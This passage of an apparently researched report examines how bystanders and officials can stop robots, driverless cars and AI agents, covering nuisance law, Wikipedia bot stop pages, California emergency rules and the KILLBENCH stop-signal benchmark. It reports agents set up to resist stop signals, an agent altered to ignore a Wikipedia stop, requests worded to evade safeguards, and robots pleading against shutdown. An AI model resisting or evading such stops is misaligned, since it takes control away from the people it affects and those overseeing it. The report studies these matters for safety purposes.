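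Stacker One credits the blocking with starting the whole legal conflict, because Waymo's lawsuit against him drew the attention of the Los Angeles Times and other publications. He may be right, although residents had also sent the city petitions and dozens of complaints, and nobody can say what the council would have done without him. The blocking also gave Waymo its main argument that the neighbours had caused their own trouble. Residents who want a court to stop a machine would probably do better to record what it does than to block it.

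### Could flooding a code repository be a nuisance?

Suppose an agent sends 300 code proposals a day to a project run by six volunteers, who can no longer find the useful ones. This is a nuisance in the everyday sense but probably not in law, because private nuisance protects interests in land and the volunteers have none at stake. Their project sits on a hosting company's servers, which they use with the company's permission.

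They might argue that the messages disturb them at home. The English Court of Appeal accepted a similar argument in *Khorasandjian v Bush* (1993), when it used nuisance law to protect a woman from harassing telephone calls at her mother's house. But four years later, in *Hunter v Canary Wharf*, the House of Lords rejected that use of nuisance law because the woman had no legal interest in the house. It also held that residents could not sue over a skyscraper that blocked their television signals. A volunteer who owns her home would have the required legal interest, but notifications that she can mute are much less intrusive than a telephone ringing at night.

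The host has a better claim, since it owns or rents the buildings where its servers stand. In *Spam—Oy, What a Nuisance!* (2004), the property scholar Adam Mossoff argued that nuisance suits junk email better than trespass to chattels does. Trespass to chattels requires harm to the machines, and Intel lost its case over a former employee's emails because it could not show any. Nuisance requires unreasonable interference with the use of a place, which a flood of messages can cause without slowing any computers. Courts have not generally adopted this argument, and closing the agent's account usually costs a host less than suing.

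Public nuisance doesn't require an interest in land, but it does require interference with a public right. Access to an open repository isn't a public right like the use of a highway, because the maintainers choose to let people read it and propose changes, and they can withdraw that permission. Harming many people isn't enough either. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), the House of Lords held that a man who had posted hundreds of racist packages to separate people had not committed a public nuisance, because he had harmed individuals and not the community as a whole. An agent that pesters a thousand projects seems to cause the same kind of harm, but one that jammed an emergency telephone line might well interfere with a public right.

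American courts disagree about how far to extend public nuisance beyond its traditional uses. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to the marketing of opioid painkillers and threw out a $465 million award, warning that the doctrine could otherwise cover almost any harmful product. A legislature could settle the question for software by statute, but it would have to define which online places count as public and how much unwanted activity is too much.

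Even then, someone would have to find the operator. Santa Monica knew where the lots were, whose cars used them and who owned the ground, so it could send its demand to all three companies. An anonymous operator who runs an agent on rented computers has no known address to send a demand to. Nuisance law sometimes holds landlords liable when they let land for a purpose that is bound to disturb the neighbours, and a statute could similarly impose duties on the company renting out the computers once it receives a complaint.

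The traditional limits on private abatement apply to software more easily than the definition of nuisance does. A maintainer could ask the operator to stop the flood of proposals, wait a reasonable time unless there is an emergency, and then close the agent's account without touching the operator's computers. The Santa Monica order would also apply fairly well, because it restricted when the lots could operate without shutting Waymo down. A court or a host could limit an agent to five proposals a day, which would let the volunteers get back to their project and the operator continue its other work.

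## Where do outsiders already hold a stop control?

Santa Monica had to go to court to close the charging lots overnight, but in a few other settings, people outside the operator's organisation can already stop a machine directly and lawfully. Such arrangements exist for bots on Wikipedia, driverless cars in California, delivery robots in Japan and, since the nineteenth century, trains. They differ a good deal in who may stop the machine, what the stop does, who may restart it, and what happens to someone who stops it without good reason.

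### Wikipedia's bots

Volunteers have run automated editing programs, or bots, on Wikipedia for more than twenty years. Most follow fixed instructions and are much simpler than an AI agent, but a faulty one can make hundreds of bad edits before anyone notices. Wikipedia's bot policy therefore requires an operator to get approval for each task from a group of experienced volunteers, usually after a short supervised trial. The bot must edit from its own account, which has to identify it as a bot and say who runs it. Editors who find a bot misbehaving can then see whom to contact, information that Shambaugh didn't have.

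Many bots also have a stop button on their user page. If a bot is causing a significant problem, or its operator has not replied and the trouble continues, editors should, under the policy, try this button first and then discuss the problem with the operator. If there is no button, or the case is urgent, they can ask the administrators to block the account, and they must tell the operator they have asked.

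The stop button is often a wiki page. The bot checks the page as it works and continues only if the page contains the right word. The policy recommends this design in some circumstances because it lets other people switch a bot off without blocking it, but operators don't have to adopt it. An operator who fears abuse can have the page protected so that only established editors, or only administrators, can change it.

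Some operators let other editors stop their bots. AnomieBOT, which does routine maintenance, has a separate shutoff page for each of its jobs, so an editor can stop one job without stopping the others. AutoWikiBrowser, a program that many people use to run bots, stops when somebody leaves a message on the bot's talk page, so an editor can halt one of these bots by posting a complaint there, even without knowing that a stop control exists.

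ClueBot NG, which reverts vandalism around the clock, has a much more restricted stop control. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, administrators can turn it off by changing a page to "False", while everyone else has to report a malfunction on a noticeboard. The likely reason is that vandals have a strong motive to stop the bot and would use a button open to everyone.

A stop page does little to keep a bot stopped. Anyone who can edit the page, including the bot's operator, can normally switch the bot back on, and the policy sets no waiting period. An administrator's block is stronger because the operator needs an administrator to lift it. The group that approves bots can also re-examine a task and withdraw its approval or attach conditions. The open stop page gives editors a working control and, in Hohfeld's terms, a privilege, but only the block is a power.

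The bot policy sets no penalty for stopping a bot wrongly. A wrong stop usually does little harm because most bot work can wait and anyone with access to the page can undo the stop in seconds. The wiki also records which account made each change, so an editor who kept stopping useful bots would soon get warnings and probably a block. The operator remains responsible for the bot's edits even after giving other people control over it, so the operator has to repair any damage and cannot excuse bad edits by pointing out that nobody stopped the bot.

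Editors also have milder tools. They can tag a page to keep bots away, although the tag works only on bots programmed to read it. Another tag shows that a major edit is in progress. A bot that follows this second tag may ignore it once two hours have passed since the last edit, so a forgotten tag does not keep the bot out for good.

All of this depends on operators wanting Wikipedia's approval. Neither TomWikiAssist nor the OpenAI agents that Greig describes had it. Editors can only block such agents, and they must first recognise the account as an agent. The Wikipedian reports that editors see this as a weakness in rules written for fast, high-volume bots, because an AI agent can edit at a person's pace.

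### Emergency crews and driverless cars in California

In July 2023 San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said her department had logged 66 incidents involving driverless taxis since May 2022. Taylor (2023) reports in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that the cars had run over hoses, caught them in their axles, blocked fire engines and driven into active fire scenes. The count comes from a department that wanted tighter rules, and it does not show how long each car delayed the crews or whether anyone was hurt as a result.

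People in the city could already stop the cars. That same month, the protest group Safe Street Rebel showed in a video that placing a traffic cone on the bonnet would disable one. But the fire crews also needed to be able to move cars and keep them away.

California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, gives emergency officials two ways to reach companies whose vehicles drive with nobody at the controls inside. The law's main duties are in section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code, reproduced by FindLaw, and took effect on 1 July 2026. Each company must run a telephone line for emergency officials whenever one of its vehicles is on a public road, and a human operator who knows what the vehicles are doing must answer within 30 seconds. Each vehicle must also carry a two-way voice link so that an official standing beside it can reach such an operator within 30 seconds.

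The remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If the car has an override for moving it on the spot, the company must give police and firefighters access to the override in an emergency and train them to use it. The law exempts heavy commercial vehicles from the voice-link and override duties, though the state's Department of Motor Vehicles may write separate rules for them.

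Officials can also clear a whole area of a company's vehicles. They send the company a message specifying the place, for example by street address or coordinates, and how long its vehicles must stay away. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that place, though a car may take longer to get out. This instruction excludes vehicles from an area rather than halting them, so if hoses already lie across the only exit, it may be better to have the car immobilised where it is.

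The California DMV put these duties into its own rules, which it announced on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars enter a closed area. Companies must also keep an up-to-date plan for dealing with emergency crews. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the plan must explain how to remove a vehicle from the road.

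The law is less clear about restarting. A company ordered to avoid an area has to wait until the order expires, and an official may extend it. But section 38751 does not specify who decides when a single immobilised car may drive on. It also sets no penalty for an official who closes an area by mistake. The main limit on officials is the definition of an emergency, a sudden event that demands immediate action to prevent or reduce loss or damage to life, health, property or essential public services. The section gives a company no way to contest an order before complying. That is reasonable during a fire, but the company and its passengers bear the consequences of a bad decision.

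This law gives other bystanders no control, but they may have an indirect route because its definition of emergency officials includes dispatchers. Someone who sees a driverless car rolling towards a crowd could call 911, and the dispatcher could then call the company's telephone line to have the car stopped. Two calls take too long if the car is a few seconds away, but might be quick enough if a car keeps driving into a flooded street.

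Japan relies more on the company's own staff. City-Yuwa Partners' *Autonomous Vehicles* describes rules that require each fully driverless operation to have a designated person in charge, who monitors the vehicle remotely or rides in it. This person must respond when the driving system meets something it cannot handle, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. The officer's signal therefore takes effect through an employee.

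### Delivery robots and the button on the pavement

Japan puts a stop control for delivery robots within reach of the public. Small, slow delivery robots have been legal on its public roads since a revised Road Traffic Act took effect in April 2023, according to *Future Perspectives on Autonomous Delivery Robots Compiled* (2025) from METI, the country's economy ministry. The Act calls them remotely operated small vehicles and limits them to 6 km/h and about the size of an electric wheelchair.

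A robot qualifies for this category only if it has an emergency stop that meets government standards, which require a push button that people can easily see and press. Because the operator is elsewhere, the people near the robot are best placed to press it. If the woman in the wheelchair can reach the button from her chair, the rule gives her much of what she could reasonably demand of a robot edging towards her. The Act also requires these robots to give way to pedestrians.

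This requirement comes close to what Hohfeld called a claim, although the authorities enforce it. It does not appear to be a power, because it concerns equipment and gives the person who pressed the button no obvious say over when the robot sets off again. Someone who repeatedly pressed the button to disrupt deliveries could probably be prosecuted for obstructing a business, which carries up to three years in prison under Japan's Penal Code. A pedestrian who pressed it out of honest fear should face little legal risk.

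The button may be less useful on the next generation of robots. A working group set up by METI has considered a medium-sized robot that would travel at up to 20 km/h along the left side of the road, and its roadmap calls for three years of intensive trials. An adult can catch up with a robot moving at 6 km/h by walking briskly, but few people could keep up with one moving at 20 km/h long enough to find and press the button. Faster robots would need a way to receive stop requests from a distance, or better brakes and sensors so that fewer people need to stop them.

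Other places have been less specific. Virginia's law on delivery robots requires brakes that can bring the robot to a controlled stop, but it does not require a button for passers-by. European machinery law requires most machines to have an emergency stop that is clearly visible and quickly accessible. It protects anyone in the danger zone, whether or not they work there, but it does not say that strangers on a pavement must be able to reach the control. From January 2027, a new Machinery Regulation will also require self-driving machines to have a function that lets a supervisor, rather than people nearby, stop them remotely.

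### A robot with published weak points

Satyress, a robotics company in California, has gone further than any of these rules in telling the public how to stop its machine. ThreeHalves, its four-legged rescue robot with a humanoid upper body, stands more than six feet tall, can carry chainsaws, and is meant for wildfires, disaster zones and toxic industrial sites. According to *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), the company's website describes two ways the robot can be stopped: fail-safe brakes and pin locks immobilise it if a system fails, and piercing its shared air reservoirs stops it moving.

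The site also lists places where the robot would struggle to follow someone. An ordinary American doorway would slow it considerably, and it cannot turn around in some narrow hallways. Satyress can fit larger horns to keep it from getting through pedestrian doors.

ThreeHalves is a doubtful precedent. Satyress is not developing it as an autonomous robot, so it is not an agent, and some people online suspect it is an art project. Piercing an air tank is also a poor way to halt a machine, because someone has to get within reach of a chainsaw with a sharp tool and the robot needs repairs afterwards. Publishing a weak point does not give strangers permission to attack the robot, and firing a gun at it could break other laws.

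Like the markings that Froomkin and Colangelo proposed, the information could still keep frightened people from overreacting. Someone who knows that a robot cannot follow them through a door can leave the room instead of attacking the robot. Delivery companies could publish similar facts about their robots, such as how far one rolls after braking, at almost no cost.

### Trains, platforms and escalators

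Railways worked through many of these questions much earlier. In 1864 a banker named Thomas Briggs was robbed and fatally injured in a locked compartment of a London train, with no way to call for help. Four years later, Parliament required trains that ran more than 20 miles without stopping to give passengers a way to alert the crew. The same section of the law set a fine of up to £5 for using it without "reasonable and sufficient cause". Britain's railway byelaws still forbid people to set off an emergency system without good cause, and the maximum fine is £1,000.

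Later versions of the cord applied the brakes directly, which is dangerous if the train stops in the wrong place. In 1972 a fire broke out on a Japanese night express in the Hokuriku Tunnel. The crew stopped at once inside the tunnel, as the rules then required, and 30 people died. The railway later told crews to keep a burning train moving until it was out of the tunnel. Whether it is safe to stop a train therefore depends on where it is, and a passenger who smells smoke may not know that.

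Under European standards for newer trains, when a passenger pulls the alarm, the driver has about ten seconds to acknowledge it before the train brakes automatically. A driver who responds in time can speak to the passenger and continue to the next station. If the train is just leaving a platform, the alarm applies the brakes immediately, because somebody may be caught in a door and the platform is a good place to stop anyway.

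This arrangement draws on both the passenger's view of the emergency in the carriage and the driver's knowledge of the tunnel ahead. The train still stops if the driver isn't paying attention. A driverless taxi could use the same rule, with a remote employee in the driver's role, but ten seconds would be far too long if the car were already rolling towards a pedestrian.

Railways have given stop controls to people outside the train as well as to passengers. In January 2001 a man fell onto the tracks at Shin-Okubo station in Tokyo, and a train killed him and two men who had climbed down to rescue him. Japanese railways then installed many more emergency buttons on platforms, so that people can signal approaching trains to stop without going onto the tracks. Many level crossings in Japan also have a button beside the road. A passer-by who sees a car stuck on the line can press it to turn on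 warning lights along the track, which signal train drivers to brake. That person may not use the railway at all, so the crossing button is perhaps the closest older equivalent to a bystander's stop power.

The button at the crossing sends a message to a driver, who may need several hundred metres to stop a fast train, so it helps only if someone presses it early enough.

American safety rules require escalators to have a red stop button at each end, under a cover that sounds an alarm when lifted. The cover discourages pranks, but anyone can still press the button without a key or password. The rules also limit how sharply the escalator may slow down, since an abrupt stop could throw riders forward.

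Restarting is deliberately harder than stopping. The button that stops an escalator cannot start it, and a member of staff has to use a key. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, a stop command must stay in force until a person resets it by hand. The reset only makes a restart possible. Someone must then start the machine separately, after checking that the danger has passed.

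Someone restarting an escalator with a key can check the steps first, but an employee restarting a delivery robot from another city usually has only its cameras and sensors to go by. Those may have missed the reason someone stopped the robot, such as a wheelchair in its way.

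## Would a bystander's stop signal work?

A stop succeeds only if a person decides to use it, the signal reaches the agent, and the agent complies. The chances multiply, so a stop can be unreliable even when each step is fairly reliable. If 50% of the people who see a problem use the stop, 90% of their signals reach the agent, and the agent complies with 80% of those, the stop works 36% of the time.

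A stop signal can fail because no bystander uses it or because the machine doesn't respond, and which failure is more likely depends on the machine. A button that cuts the power to a delivery robot works whatever the robot's software is doing, so the main doubt is whether anyone will press it. The editors who tried to stop TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia were willing to act, but their signal worked only if a program read it and acted on it. Psychologists and robot designers have studied whether people will act, and computer scientists have recently begun to measure whether agents comply.

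### Switching off a robot that objects

People are slower to switch off a robot that asks them not to, and some won't do it at all. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 85 people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each person planned a week with the robot and played a question game with it. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, the robot protested and said it was scared. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 people whose robot stayed silent. Those who tried to switch off a protesting robot hesitated for 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for a silent one.

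The voice had only offered participants a choice, so those who left the robot on were not disobeying anyone. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) instead told 106 students at the start to switch Nao off when they finished their task. As each student was about to do so, the robot asked them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirty-five did not switch it off when they heard this, and the students took 19.6 seconds on average to decide. At 6 km/h, the limit for small delivery robots in Japan, a machine travels about 33 metres in that time. But the robot protested to every student, so the experiment cannot show how many would have hesitated if it had said nothing.

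Other experiments found people much more willing. In a 2007 study that Őrsi and colleagues describe, participants believed that switching off a robot would erase its memory and personality. All of them switched it off, although they took almost three times as long if the robot had been clever and agreeable in a game beforehand. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, most participants did not protest when asked to hit a robot with a mallet, and only three refused. An experimenter's instructions seem to reassure people that they are allowed to act. Pedestrians would not have those instructions, but a clear label on the robot might give them some of the same reassurance.

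None of these robots was threatening anyone, and people would presumably hesitate less if one were. Delivery robots also don't usually plead not to be stopped. The results are mainly a reason not to build machines that plead with people trying to stop them.

Even people willing to stop an agent may struggle to use the control. Of the 71 participants who tried to switch Nao off in the 2018 experiment, 35 needed more than one attempt and 11 needed the experimenter's help, although the experimenter had shown all of them the button beforehand. Nao shuts down only if someone holds the button down, while a short press produces a status report. Requiring a long press may be sensible for preventing accidental shutdowns, but it is a poor design for an emergency stop that strangers have to use without instructions.

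The way a machine stops also affects how people feel about having stopped it. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to sort screws while an industrial robot arm appeared to watch them, and then to turn it off. In one condition, the motors all cut out at once, as they normally do, and most participants described the arm as having died. In the other, the arm slowly folded inward first, and most said it had gone to sleep. The study did not test whether an unpleasant shutdown discourages people from stopping a robot again. Designers would also have to be careful with the gentler shutdown, because the arm is still moving near the person who wanted it to stop.

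### Passers-by who leave the robot alone

Most people who pass a robot on the street may not notice it, and so never decide whether to stop it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, built a robot resembling a delivery robot and staged it getting stuck at a leaf-filled puddle on a Sydney university campus. It displayed a request for help behind a pair of lenses that people could look into, and the researchers later added a waving flag and a beep. People intervened 29 times in 15.5 hours. The researchers' estimates of foot traffic imply that about 13,000 people walked past in that time, most of them without noticing the robot.

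The researchers interviewed 21 people who had noticed the machine but moved on. Nine had not realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine knew it was in difficulty but still did nothing. Five of them said it was somebody else's property, and some worried about breaking something that looked expensive. Three felt unqualified and thought the job needed a professional.

Helping a robot stuck in a puddle is less urgent than stopping a dangerous one, but the same doubts about property, damage and competence could easily keep someone from pressing a stop button. Real danger does not always overcome these doubts, as the riders who walked past the escalator button in Somerville showed. A label could address them by stating that anyone may press the button and that doing so will not damage the robot. Seeing someone else step in may also help, since Yu and colleagues saw several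 passers-by approach only after watching others do so.

Some people also go on trusting a machine after seeing it fail. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* describes a virtual-reality experiment, led by the University of California, Merced, in which nearly three in five participants followed a robot into mortal danger in a burning building, even after it had lost its way and admitted mistakes. Experience may not make people more watchful, either. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent give it more freedom than beginners do but don't intervene much more often. A bystander has less reason to keep watching than these users, who have a stake in the result.

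Giving somebody the job of watching makes a stop more likely. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes workshops in which dancers moved beside robot arms while another person stood with a hand over a red button. In one session, an arm came close to a dancer's thigh, and the person at the button cut the power. She then said "sorry", even though stopping the robot was her job. The arm froze, but a second robot nearby carried on. The participants also discussed whether an expert in robots or an expert in dance should hold the button, because it was hard to foresee what the arm would do next.

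### How KILLBENCH tests stop signals

For software agents, the most detailed evidence on compliance comes from KILLBENCH, a set of web tasks that Lee, Kim and Park present in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025). They distinguish two ways an external stop signal can fail. Delivery fails if the agent never sees the signal, perhaps because it doesn't visit the right page or its software drops that part of the text. Compliance fails if the agent reads the signal but carries on.

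KILLBENCH measures only whether agents comply with a stop signal once it reaches them. It holds delivery fixed by putting each signal on the second page an agent visits, in a form the agent's software passes to the model. Real agents read pages in different ways, and some would miss the signal, so the benchmark's halt rates are upper limits on the rates the same signals would achieve in use.

The 550 harmful tasks, all run on test websites, include harassment, spreading misinformation, collecting personal details and scanning websites for security flaws. The researchers worded the requests to get past the models' safeguards, because a model that refuses at once never reaches the signal. Another 250 tasks are harmless and show whether a signal also stops agents that are doing nothing wrong.

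Four models, GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, each ran as three agents. One read pages as text, one could also see images, and one was set up to resist stop signals. A thirteenth agent ran on a version of Qwen3.5 with its safety training removed.

The researchers tested each agent with four kinds of signal, in separate runs. The first was a direct command to stop, and the second was a legal notice citing real laws on computer misuse. The third was a learned text: one model proposed wordings, other models served as test subjects, and an algorithm chose the wording that worked most widely. The fourth was a string of gibberish optimised to make one small model refuse its task.

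A signal gets credit only if the agent stops on first meeting it, before doing anything harmful. Some agents refuse the task before they see any signal, so the researchers leave those runs out of the calculation:

halt rate = share of runs that stop at the signal ÷ (1 − share that refused earlier)

The legal notice, for example, stopped the text-only GPT-5.2 agent in 53.8% of all harmful tasks. The agent had already refused 26.7%, so the notice halted about 73% of the remaining tasks (53.8 / 73.3).

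### Which agents stopped

Across the 13 agents, the average halt rate was 47.1% for the learned text, 46.3% for the direct command, 22.6% for the legal notice and 3.7% for the gibberish. The difference between the learned text and the command is too small to mean much, because each agent did the tasks only once with each signal. The hand-written command did about as well as a text that took a long automated search to find, which is rather encouraging for bystanders.

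The gibberish failed largely because it was fitted to one model. It stopped about 14% of runs on that model, under the conditions it was optimised for, and 3% on a different model. Bystanders seldom know which model a stranger's agent uses, so a signal that must be tailored to the model is of little use to them.

Results varied far more between models than between types of harmful task. The learned text stopped the image-reading Grok-4.3 agent 98% of the time but the equivalent Gemma 4 agent only 26%. The legal notice stopped 73% of runs on the text-only GPT-5.2 agent, 28% on Grok-4.3 and 3% on Gemma 4. On the model without safety training, the legal notice stopped under 1% of runs, while the direct command still stopped 36% and the learned text 39%.

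Lee and colleagues suggest that a model without its safety training loses its respect for the law but still tends to follow the other two texts because they resemble instructions. This is plausible, but they tested only one such model. If they are right, a legal notice is a poor defence against deliberate misuse, because someone who wants an agent to do harm can choose a model that ignores it.

The agents set up to resist stop signals were harder to stop. The learned text halted them 16.4% of the time on average, and the direct command 7.7%. TomWikiAssist's operator apparently made a change with a similar effect after the first stop on Wikipedia. A bystander's text may therefore work on an agent whose operator has never thought about stop signals, but an operator who objects to interruptions can weaken it considerably.

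Some of the recorded halts may have had nothing to do with the signals, because GPT-5.2 abandoned 62% of the harmful tasks even with no signal on the page. The gibberish is a rough check, since it appeared in the same place as the other texts but meant nothing. It stopped the text-only GPT-5.2 agent in only 11% of runs. An AI judge also read the agents' written reasoning and found that this agent cited the legal notice in 97% of its halts there. The signals therefore probably caused most of the recorded halts.

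### Harmless agents stop too

The signals performed much worse on selectivity, which is how well a signal halts harmful agents while leaving harmless ones running. Harmless agents running on GPT-5.2 finished 78.66% of their tasks with no signal, 22.00% with the learned text, and almost none with the legal notice or the direct command.

| Signal | Mean halt rate on harmful tasks, 13 agents | Harmless tasks finished, GPT-5.2 |
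|---|---:|---:|
| No signal | n/a | 78.66% |
| Learned text | 47.1% | 22.00% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.80% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.60% |
| Optimised gibberish | 3.7% | 48.39% |

The gibberish looks gentle only because it hardly stops anything. Even so, it cost harmless agents 30 percentage points, perhaps by confusing them.

Lee and colleagues measure the trade-off by dividing the percentage points of harmless work lost by the percentage points of harmful tasks halted. On GPT-5.2, the learned text halted 49.96% of all harmful tasks, so its ratio is (78.66 − 22.00) ÷ 49.96, or 1.13. The ratio is 1.47 for the direct command, 2.42 for the legal notice and 4.95 for the gibberish. Even the best signal lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks by more than it raised the halt rate for harmful ones.

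The damage would depend on how many of the agents visiting a page were harmful. If five in every hundred were harmful and all hundred behaved like the GPT-5.2 agents, the learned text would halt two or three of the harmful agents and prevent about 54 of the 95 harmless ones from finishing their work.

That may be acceptable to a website that wants no agents at all. The legal notice bans every automated visitor, so a harmless agent that stops is doing what the owner asked. Selectivity matters much more to a volunteer who wants to stop one agent on a page that many other agents read, perhaps including one that is summarising the page for a blind user.

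A site's owner could limit the damage by putting signals only where harm is most likely, such as on payment pages or bulk data export tools, as Lee and colleagues propose. They also suggest developing signals that tell an agent to stop only if its task is unauthorised. A conditional signal would spare more harmless agents if it worked. But it would rely on the agent to judge its own task, and an agent already carrying out a harmful task has either misjudged it or disregarded the problem.

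The benchmark has other limits. The researchers ran each combination of agent and signal only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs. They measured selectivity only on GPT-5.2. All the agents worked on websites, so the results may not carry over to agents that control robots or run code. KILLBENCH records whether an agent stopped, but not whether an agent that continued would have succeeded at its harmful task.

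Newer models have replaced those in the test, and it is hard to predict whether they would be easier to stop. Developers are trying to protect agents from prompt injection, in which a stranger plants text that hijacks an agent. A bystander's stop signal reaches the agent the same way, so better protection could make the signal less effective unless developers make an exception for it.

### Stops that do not depend on the agent

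An emergency-stop button largely avoids the problem of compliance. Lee and colleagues point out that the ability to halt an industrial machine belongs to its surroundings, not to the running process. The red button in the dance workshop worked this way. It cut the power, and the arm froze regardless of what its software had planned. It was also selective, because the other robot kept moving. If a delivery robot has a working button of this kind, the button's reliability depends mostly on whether someone nearby notices it, can reach it and feels entitled to press it.

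A button that only sends a stop request to the robot's software is less certain to work, since a software fault could block the request. Cutting the power is risky for machines that need it to brake or stay upright. For these machines, a separate safety circuit is probably better, one that brings the machine to a safe state without relying on the software that drives it.

For software, the nearest equivalent is a cut-off at the company that supplies the model or the computers. The company can stop serving the model or close the operator's account, and either works whether or not the agent is willing to comply. OpenAI's central system for halting its own models works this way. A cut-off can also be fairly selective if staff can identify the right account and suspend only that one. A company can also build a stop text into the model itself, but Olejnik explains in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines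 with prompt-level kill switches* that such a text can halt harmless work or an automated audit too.

Someone else operates the cut-off, so a bystander has to work out which company to contact, reach a person there and convince them that the agent is causing harm. Hugging Face could not have done this during the attack on it, because it did not know whose agents were attacking it. Even if a bystander convinces a supplier, that supplier may not be able to stop the agent alone, as with MJ Rathbun.

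## What harm could a stop power do?

A stop can hurt someone even if it works every time. A bystander may choose the wrong moment or the wrong machine, and some people will stop machines out of malice. Honest mistakes are probably the larger problem, partly because a stopped machine is not always safe.

### Where a machine can safely stop

The safe state for a stopped machine depends on the situation. For road vehicles, engineers call this state a minimal risk condition. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision when a trip cannot continue. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might move to the hard shoulder, slow down gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow shuttle in a town might stop at once if its forward lidar, the laser scanner that detects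 obstacles ahead, is damaged.

Regulators have largely let manufacturers choose how and where a driverless vehicle stops. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June. According to draft UN guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements specify when a vehicle must reach a "minimal risk condition", but not how or where. It could stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the motorway or drive to the nearest parking space. A bystander who signals a car to stop therefore cannot know which it will do. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) adds that the term "minimal risk condition" overstates the vehicle's safety, since the vehicle need only be stopped and stable, and another response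 might carry less risk.

### When 829 cars met a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests piled up faster than staff could answer them. Some cars sat at junctions while they waited.

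Although no bystander stopped them, these cars provide some of the best evidence of what happens when many machines halt where they are, each for a sensible reason. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says ordinary traffic and other drivers' behaviour may have caused some of the stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote in a summary that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

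*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's side. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, where other firefighters had already arrived. At the substation, firefighters had to move a car to let more units through. Seven incidents blocked public transport, one of them for 41 minutes. The agency says its staff were too busy to record everything, and that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

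Emergency dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo. They called its emergency line 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on it, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. because ending the rides did not immediately clear the cars from the streets. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free one before moving the next.

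Waymo has since added an alert for surges in confirmation requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. California's 30-second limit for answering emergency officials took effect on 1 July 2026. Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during that year's Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

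A stop power could cause a similar jam. If an earthquake frightened hundreds of people into stopping the nearest driverless car, each might be acting reasonably, but none would know about the others. Only the operator or the city could see that the streets were filling with stopped cars.

### A car that should have stayed where it was

It can also be dangerous for a car to move again after it has stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with the woman underneath. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) found that the car travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, and that this may have injured her further.

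Pulling over is sensible after many collisions because it clears the road, but in this case the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the federal road safety agency's closing summary, records that Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles because a car might try to pull over when it should have stayed still.

Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move away quickly. He thinks a car should wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if it holds up other vehicles. That seems right for a car that may have someone underneath it. But in the power cut, cars blocked the road because they were waiting for remote staff. No fixed rule about whether to move or stay would have worked in both cases.

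A bystander with a stop button probably could not have prevented the dragging, because the car came to rest about seven seconds after it set off, leaving very little time to reach it. A button that triggered the usual pullover could also have made things worse. A bystander did help by calling 911 within about two minutes, whereas Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever contacted emergency services. When rescuers arrived, they asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car where it was. By then they needed to be sure it would stay stopped, and a button that the operator can override does not ensure that.

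The aftermath is also a reason to review a disputed stop using the machine's recordings as well as the operator's account. Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, although it had given the agency the full video. It later agreed to pay $1.5 million under the agency's *Consent Order*.

### Stopping software halfway through a task

Engineers call an operation atomic if it either finishes completely or leaves everything as it was. A bank's database can treat a transfer between two of its own accounts this way, restoring both balances if something interrupts it. An agent's task often involves several organisations' systems, and usually no single system can undo all of it.

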